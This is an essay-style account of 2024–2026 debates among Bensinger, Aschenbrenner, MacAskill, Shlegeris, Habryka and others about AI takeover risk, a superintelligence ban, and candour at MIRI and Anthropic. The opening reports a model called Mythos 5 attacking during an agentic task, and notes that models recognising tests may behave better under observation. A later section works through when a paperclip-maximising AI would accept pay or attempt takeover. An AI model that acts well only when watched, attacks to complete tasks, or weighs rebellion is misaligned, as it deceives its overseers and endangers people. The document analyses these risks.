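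However, the newer models said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they recognised the test. If so, their lower attack rate is weaker evidence of how they would behave outside the test. Bensinger's diamond-making AI is an extreme case of the same problem, because nobody can learn its real goal by watching it behave well.

The incident counts against Barnett's claim that models do what people mean, at least when they work as agents on long tasks with their safeguards off. A model that had learned mainly to finish its tasks might attack just to finish one, so the incident doesn't show that Mythos 5 has a hidden goal. Many people who reject MIRI's wider theory would also expect this behavior.

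### Aschenbrenner's project and Bensinger's ban

If alignment is as hard as Bensinger thinks, government action matters a great deal. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. According to Kannegieter (2024), he argued that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, notes that Aschenbrenner expected the American state to absorb the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028.

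In *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, Bensinger (2024) agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence was more likely 5 or 15 years away than 50, that mistakes with it could kill everyone, and that the AI companies were not serious about the danger. But he thought Aschenbrenner was wrong to treat superintelligence as a weapon that one country could win with. He thought it was more like a doomsday device, which would destroy its builders along with everyone else.

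In a comment under the post, Bensinger gave three reasons why the plan looked unworkable. It needs major scientific breakthroughs within a few years, including solutions to problems nobody yet knows about. Those breakthroughs have to come from alignment and related research, which had moved more slowly than forecasters expected, while AI's abilities had advanced faster. It also needs a huge government bureaucracy to act with extreme precision, although many of its staff will inevitably have wrong beliefs about AGI. He compared this to hoping that an excellent bureaucracy would quickly open a thirty-digit combination lock. He added that the government could do everything right and still fail, because the United States could lose its lead if superintelligence needed less computing power than Aschenbrenner expected.

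Bensinger wanted the United States to lead an international alliance to prohibit AI smarter than people. If some governments weren't ready for that, they could first confine advanced AI development to a small number of monitored computing centres, under the same rules for every country, to make a later shutdown possible. He argued that a ban would be much less demanding for governments, because they ban things all the time and copy each other's laws. Whether to allow the technology is also a yes-or-no question, and he saw a lot of support already for "no". He thought it would even help if governments overreacted somewhat, since they are unlikely to get the restrictions exactly right.

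The comparison with the lock is right about precision, because a clumsy ban can still work, whereas a slightly misaligned superintelligence may not be survivable. But it is misleading about what comes after the decision, when governments would have to find hidden computing centres, agree on inspections and keep enforcing the rules for as long as alignment remains unsolved, while chips and algorithms keep improving. One commenter wrote that "step 1: get everyone to agree with me" is the start of many terrible plans, and that even a small lapse in the will to enforce a halt could quickly become a catastrophe.

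Another commenter quoted Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty. Aschenbrenner argued that once both governments take AGI seriously enough to worry about safety, they will also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good, so each will be tempted to break the agreement. He thought climate treaties were a much easier problem and had gone badly. Bensinger answered that Aschenbrenner's plan needs a strange American government, one that understands the danger well enough to build superintelligence safely but gambles the country's existence on it when it could work with its allies to block the technology. A commenter suggested that a treaty would have very good prospects if both governments believed that nobody can control superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's position is stronger if that belief is false.

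A lot depends on how likely disaster is without a ban. The first commenter attributed an estimate of 5% to Aschenbrenner and 90% to MIRI. If a campaign for a ban has a one-in-five chance of success, and success removes the risk while failure leaves it unchanged, the campaign cuts the risk from 90% to 72% on MIRI's view, but only from 5% to 4% on Aschenbrenner's. Losing time or a lead over China might easily add more than one percentage point of risk, but it is much harder to believe that it would add eighteen.

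In the same discussion, Bensinger wrote that alignment researchers, as a group, had so far "mainly had the effect of shortening timelines", meaning that they had brought AGI closer. He thought some of their work sped up the field and some gave companies a justification for competing harder. He still wanted alignment research to continue, but not at the expense of a halt. He gave no examples, which makes the claim hard to assess. One possible example is training models on people's ratings of their answers, a method that safety researchers helped develop and that made chatbots much more useful. But people would also need methods like this to align AI, so the work didn't necessarily do more harm than good, even though it sped up the field.

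### How the claims look after 2026

Bensinger wrote in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party's appetite for AGI seemed "remarkably small". He expected the party to be more worried about losing a race, or losing power, than excited about winning. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. One stated aim was to prevent misuse. The proposal suggests that the government was more interested in the technology than Bensinger described, though it doesn't show that China is racing to build superintelligence.

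He was more accurate about China's willingness to talk. Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US had announced a dialogue between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China, in its account, said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Trump gave no details. Earlier that month he had said he didn't mind guardrails provided they did not leave the US far behind China, as Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*. Aschenbrenner expected that condition to make any treaty unstable.

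The best evidence that governments can act quickly comes from the United States, where the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. This required no scientific breakthrough or treaty, which supports Bensinger's view that stopping something is easier than aligning it. But the models were back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the administration's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

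A licensing system lets a government decide which models companies may release and when. Bensinger was asking governments to stop companies from building more capable models, and neither the June order nor the talks with China did that. In 2026 he conceded that a remark he had made about bans was "too glib".

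## 2025 and 2026: disputes over MIRI's book, Anthropic and effective altruism

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that makes MIRI's case for a halt. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, reviewed it on Twitter that month and said he was disappointed. Bensinger published a long reply on Twitter and LessWrong, and soon apologised for part of it.

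### MacAskill's review

MacAskill objected mostly to the book's confidence. The book compares training an AI to human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. MacAskill answered that AI developers, unlike evolution, can try to make a model keep its intended goals in unfamiliar conditions, by training and testing it in many kinds of situation. He also thought the book treated every flaw in an AI's goals as catastrophic. He imagined a superintelligence that wants only paperclips but dislikes risk, and so might prefer a guaranteed salary to attempting a takeover that could get it shut down.

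He also complained that the book skips the period he considers crucial, when AI systems are about as capable as people. Developers could then use huge amounts of AI labour to help align the next, slightly more capable generation, and repeat this with each generation after it. He called a halt extremely unlikely and said that a badly designed one could let laggards catch up with the leading companies. He thought the idea distracted from more practical measures.

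Bensinger concluded that MacAskill was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". He listed five premises he thought this plan needed, and wrote that it was hard to be more than 90% sure of all of them together, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. He added that people would stop their families from boarding a plane with those odds.

Some of Bensinger's reply is sound even if he misread MacAskill. To criticise relying on gradual progress, he imagined a ruler who thinks a general can't stage a coup because the army grows by only one soldier a day. Tests on a general too weak to succeed reveal little about one who is strong enough, however slowly he gained that strength. Bensinger also pointed out that Christiano, who did the most to popularise the expectation of smooth progress, had in 2018 given a sudden jump a 30% chance. In 2022 Christiano said he might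 raise that to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, which he later lost. These are good reasons not to rely on smooth progress, but they don't show that AI labour would achieve too little during a gradual period. MacAskill asked how anyone could be confident of that, and said he still hadn't seen the case for it.

MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misunderstood him, and listed the worst cases:

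- He doesn't want governments to sit back, and he is in favour of their being able to monitor computing power.
- He expects AI systems that do AI research to speed up progress massively. His best guess is three to five years of progress in one year, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance to a much larger jump.
- He doesn't trust the builders of superintelligence to use it wisely, and expects people to ruin the future even if alignment goes well.
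- He doesn't advocate racing. He does lean towards thinking that faster progress right now is mildly good, partly because society would wake up to the danger earlier.
- He doesn't want to stake everything on one plan, and thinks that this describes the book better than it describes him.

MacAskill puts the risk of AI takeover at 1 to 10%, depending on the exact definition. He said he shares a broader position with Christiano and others, that the risk is high but not extremely high ("e.g. 1%-40%") and that people should do everything that helps a bit, including slowing AI down at the most dangerous stage. He conceded that he had worded his sentence about regulation poorly and that readers who didn't know his other work might have missed how worried he was.

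The two men therefore disagree more about whether anything short of a halt would be enough than about whether slowing down would be useful. MacAskill thinks many small measures add up. One commenter asked how they could together delay AGI by several decades, and why "propose to the public a plan that would actually work" couldn't be one of them.

### The chat with Shlegeris

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote to Bensinger privately because the reply had shocked him. At first he had thought Bensinger was being dishonest or careless, but he had come to suspect that Bensinger was sincerely confused. He said that MIRI's staff often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as "plan Y guarantees that this will be fine", when Y may not be a plan. For example, someone who expects AI to improve gradually is making a prediction, and may still want governments to step in.

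Shlegeris asked what Bensinger had made of MacAskill's line that the risk of misaligned takeover is "enormously important". Bensinger said it hadn't stuck out to him. He still partly associated MacAskill with an older, more relaxed outlook, and thought the words might be a polite way of describing a risk of one in ten thousand. He admitted that he had been overconfident, and said he should have asked MacAskill which of two awkward consequences he accepted instead of arguing against a best guess at his view.

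He still expected the review to leave readers much more misinformed. He doubted that many would finish it knowing that MacAskill found the situation scary, thought the companies reckless or supported monitoring of computing power. He would have felt "dramatically more positive" if MacAskill had added one sentence saying that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. He also found it funny that people cared so little about what he saw as a dozen misrepresentations of MIRI in the review.

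Shlegeris disagreed about the effect on readers. He pointed out that the book mainly argues for a much stronger claim, that superintelligence on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, so a reviewer may fairly respond to that claim. Zvi reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Shlegeris nonetheless called the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the basic risk for a general audience, though he would tell people to skip the third, which contains the policy proposals.

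Bensinger's reading went well beyond what MacAskill had written. Shlegeris and Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, both found it inaccurate, as did the AI model Claude when Shlegeris asked it to check. But Bensinger was right that the review left out something important. If MacAskill agreed with MIRI on so much, over a hundred thousand Twitter users could have read his review without learning that he did.

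### Harms on salaries, and the eight GPUs

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, had read a draft of the reply and warned that some readers would think MIRI was treating MacAskill as an extremist. He didn't press the point because he assumed Bensinger knew more about MacAskill's views. He later apologised to MacAskill, and Bensinger added his own apology to Harms's post.

Harms also said that MacAskill had changed his mind about imperfect alignment. He had believed that any AI powerful enough to disempower people would do so if its goals were even slightly wrong, but he now thought that a nearly corrigible AI might let people correct the remaining flaws. He still expected AI companies to be too careless to build one.

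He was less convinced by the paperclip AI with a salary. A philosopher who was writing a paper with MacAskill on the idea explained that the AI could value each additional unit of pay less than the last. If it values its total pay at the square root of the number of units, a 90% chance of a 36-unit salary is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 to it, and a 50% chance of gaining 100 units through a takeover is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. It takes the salary, although the takeover has the higher expected payout, 50 units against 32.4.

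Harms replied that cooperating may be the riskier choice for the AI, because people or later AIs might replace it. If it has only a 40% chance of being paid, the salary's expected value is 2.4 and it rebels. His correspondent accepted that the scheme works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, but expected this to hold for moderately powerful systems, which could do useful safety research. The scheme does not protect against an AI that is confident it would win.

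Bensinger also made a smaller correction about the book's policy. While defending MacAskill, Habryka had described it as a ban on owning more than eight GPUs, the chips that run most AI. Bensinger called this a straw man. The book suggests eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 as a possible threshold for international monitoring, which would check that nobody is using the chips to bring superintelligence closer. He quoted the book's online supplement, which says that such chips cost around $30,000 each and are tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers. A reader objected that they are nowhere near thousands of times better than gaming graphics cards. One of the supplement's authors agreed that the gap with the best consumer cards is probably less than tenfold, and expected a treaty to cover some desktop cards too. The rule would therefore be milder than a ban on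 ownership, but it might affect more people than Bensinger's answer suggested.

### Bensinger's charges against effective altruism and Anthropic

The second dispute began on Twitter in the spring of 2026. Bensinger had said that effective altruism's effect on AI risk was only about 55% likely to be positive, and someone asked what the bad parts were. He posted his answer as a separate tweet without that context. Another user copied it to a LessWrong shortform thread, along with a reply by the blogger Scott Alexander.

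Bensinger first accused effective altruists of supplying early money and staff to two of the leading AI companies. He also accused them of spinning what they say for strategic reasons and using modesty as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome views. He then turned to "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", meaning Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and people around Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025). He wrote that they expect vastly superhuman AI soon but think it unscientific to discuss dangers that nobody can observe yet. He said they also demand proof from anyone who says that alignment is too hard or that governments can cooperate, and play down their fears now to keep their influence for later.

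Alexander answered that this was false. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance of doom at 50% and said he would probably pause AI development if everyone thought as he did. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He had also said he wished there were five to ten years before AGI, but that an enforceable agreement with China to slow down would be very hard to get.

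Anthropic's leaders have made other statements that support Alexander. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called it absurd to think there was nothing to worry about and wrote that humanity needs to wake up. Jack Clark, a co-founder, gave a talk at a Berkeley conference that was published in Import AI as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He recalled being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom, and compared humanity today to that child.

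Bensinger replied that he had never denied such statements exist. He was asking whether an uninformed person would learn how dangerous the situation is from Anthropic's average statement, weighted by how visible the company tries to make it. He said Amodei gave his 25% estimate on a stage because someone asked, and that outsiders have no idea what "really, really badly" means. Amodei had spoken to lawmakers of the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks", although he expects very powerful AI within years. Bensinger also quoted the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought Amodei's essay gave the false impression that Anthropic has alignment "covered".

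Nobody in the thread counted Anthropic's statements, so Bensinger's claim about the average rests on his examples. The example about lawmakers is the most persuasive, because it compares what Amodei told officials with what he expects. The 25% figure is harder to use against him. Shlegeris thinks Amodei sincerely puts the risk of misaligned takeover below 5%, and Alexander added that Amodei worries a good deal about permanent dictatorship. If they are right, Amodei doesn't have a fear of takeover like MIRI's to hide. Shlegeris calls that opinion indefensible, but Amodei could be wrong about the risk without lacking candour.

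Bensinger also made the harsher accusation that Anthropic had lied, both to the public and to investors. He wrote that it misled the public by presenting its responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs before advancing its AI further, as a binding commitment, and that it lied to investors about not speeding up the field. He cited no documents for either charge in that reply.

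### Whether MIRI started the race or sabotages others

Alexander also argued that MIRI had helped to cause the problem. He said it introduced DeepMind to its funders, got Sam Altman and Elon Musk interested in AI, and built up excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley, and that more concern for public relations might have prevented this. Bensinger called the story a myth that spreads because it is funny, and pointed to MIRI's long-standing caution about speeding AI up. He added that someone could consider MIRI as guilty as the companies and still think Anthropic irresponsible. The second answer is better because it doesn't depend on a disputed history. Another commenter noted that people with a reputation for strategic communication also create a lot of excitement about AI, so past hype can't be explained simply by too little strategy.

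Alexander's last objection was that everyone should try many desperate plans at once, but MIRI and a few others were trying to sabotage every plan except their own. He expected that without safety-minded people in the companies, xAI, Meta and OpenAI would race each other with hardly any alignment work. Bensinger had also remarked that governments readily ban things, which Alexander called "too glib" because no government had banned anything so valuable and so far along. Bensinger agreed that the remark was too glib as an argument that a ban would be easy, but he had meant it to correct people who dismiss the possibility. He thought a ban was "hard but maybe doable".

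On sabotage, he asked how a tweet could stop anyone at Anthropic from doing research. He pointed out that Amodei had himself criticised views like MIRI's as quasi-religious in his essay, and had dismissed cooperation with China, a dismissal that could also be self-fulfilling. He recalled that when MIRI privately doubted OpenAI in its early days, people said it was crucial to support Altman and Musk because nobody could trust Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. He thought the same people were now making the same mistake with Anthropic, confusing a company slightly better than its rivals with one good enough to succeed.

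Shlegeris thought both men were badly confused. He told Alexander that MIRI spends almost all of its effort warning about misalignment and arguing for a pause, and very little attacking other safety advocates. Alexander accepted this, apologised, and narrowed his complaint to the campaign group PauseAI, Bensinger and perhaps Yudkowsky. Shlegeris also wrote that Bensinger should be ashamed of the tweet, and that people should place "very little trust" in his claims about what others believe.

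Bensinger apologised for sounding harsher than he meant and for seeming to condemn everyone at Open Philanthropy. He called his description of Amodei's circle needlessly confusing and sloppy, and said he had sarcastically built his criticisms into his summary of their views. He had done this on purpose, hoping to wake some of them up, because years of milder conversations hadn't changed their course. But months earlier he had told Shlegeris that he should have questioned MacAskill instead of arguing with a guess at his views. This time he wrote a version of other people's views that he knew they wouldn't accept. He kept his broader criticism of effective altruism's culture, but was unsure how much of the blame belonged to Open Philanthropy, to people in Oxford or to MIRI itself.

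### Habryka's partial defence

Habryka agreed that the tweet was partly a caricature, but thought Shlegeris was defending the wrong people. Shlegeris had named Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and others who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy in 2022, and none of them still worked there. Habryka found the tweet reasonably accurate about Anthropic's leaders and the current heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He saw these groups as closely connected, and estimated that about 55% of the movement's safety staff, weighted by talent, work at Anthropic.

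Shlegeris replied that many of Bensinger's complaints were about the past, so it was natural to think of people who worked there then. He also said that the leaders Habryka named disagree with one another. Amodei, for instance, doubts that intelligence far above the human level brings large returns, so he doesn't fit the claim that these people expect vastly superhuman AI.

The two were closer on Anthropic itself. Shlegeris had already called the charge about refusing to speculate a reasonable, if simple, statement of Anthropic's position, and the charge about double standards of proof "somewhat reasonable". He rejected the third charge, and said he had never felt any pressure from Open Philanthropy's AI staff to play down his concerns. Habryka, by contrast, believed Coefficient Giving had cut off funding largely to punish people who spoke too freely. Lightcone had lost its own funding, so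 he had both first-hand knowledge and a grievance. Shlegeris regretted that decision but thought Habryka's general account was wrong. They were describing how different people were treated, so both reports could be true.

### How plainly to speak

Both disputes were largely about how openly people who fear AI takeover should say so. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), Soares had written that listeners pick up on a speaker's shame about believing that AI will kill everyone, and treat the speaker accordingly. They are more likely to take the threat seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious and serious. Soares explained in the message that Bensinger relayed that this doesn't require anyone to be rude.

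By that standard, Bensinger had a fair complaint about MacAskill's review, in which MacAskill mentions an enormous risk but doesn't say how alarming he finds the situation. Soares's advice is less help with Bensinger's own mistakes. Bensinger was candid about his fears and reasonably civil to MacAskill, but he was wrong about what MacAskill thought, and avoiding that kind of error requires checking what people believe as well as speaking plainly.

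Public candour may also achieve less than MIRI hopes. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy argued in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on the worst risks comes from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. His examples include export controls on chips and AI companies' scaling policies. He granted that public argument may be necessary and had influenced many of those people. The scaling policies are a weak example if Bensinger is right that Anthropic's was never binding, but the export controls don't depend on a company's promise.

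MacAskill thought MIRI's message could do harm. He had tried to persuade someone rich enough to double the money going to AI safety, and failed because the person took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI, which they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was a big factor, though he didn't think such effects justify misleading people about one's views. Zvi thinks people who believe in smaller measures should argue for those and add that they would support the larger demand, while people who expect small measures to fail should say so instead. Following Zvi's advice would have met most of Bensinger's complaint about the review without requiring MacAskill to endorse the book.

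A commenter who briefs European officials on AI thought the argument was secondary. They roughly estimated that 2% of the policymakers they deal with know enough about the risk to have an opinion, another 10% have heard of it mostly from people who dismiss it, and the other 88% have never had a conversation about it, whether blunt or careful.
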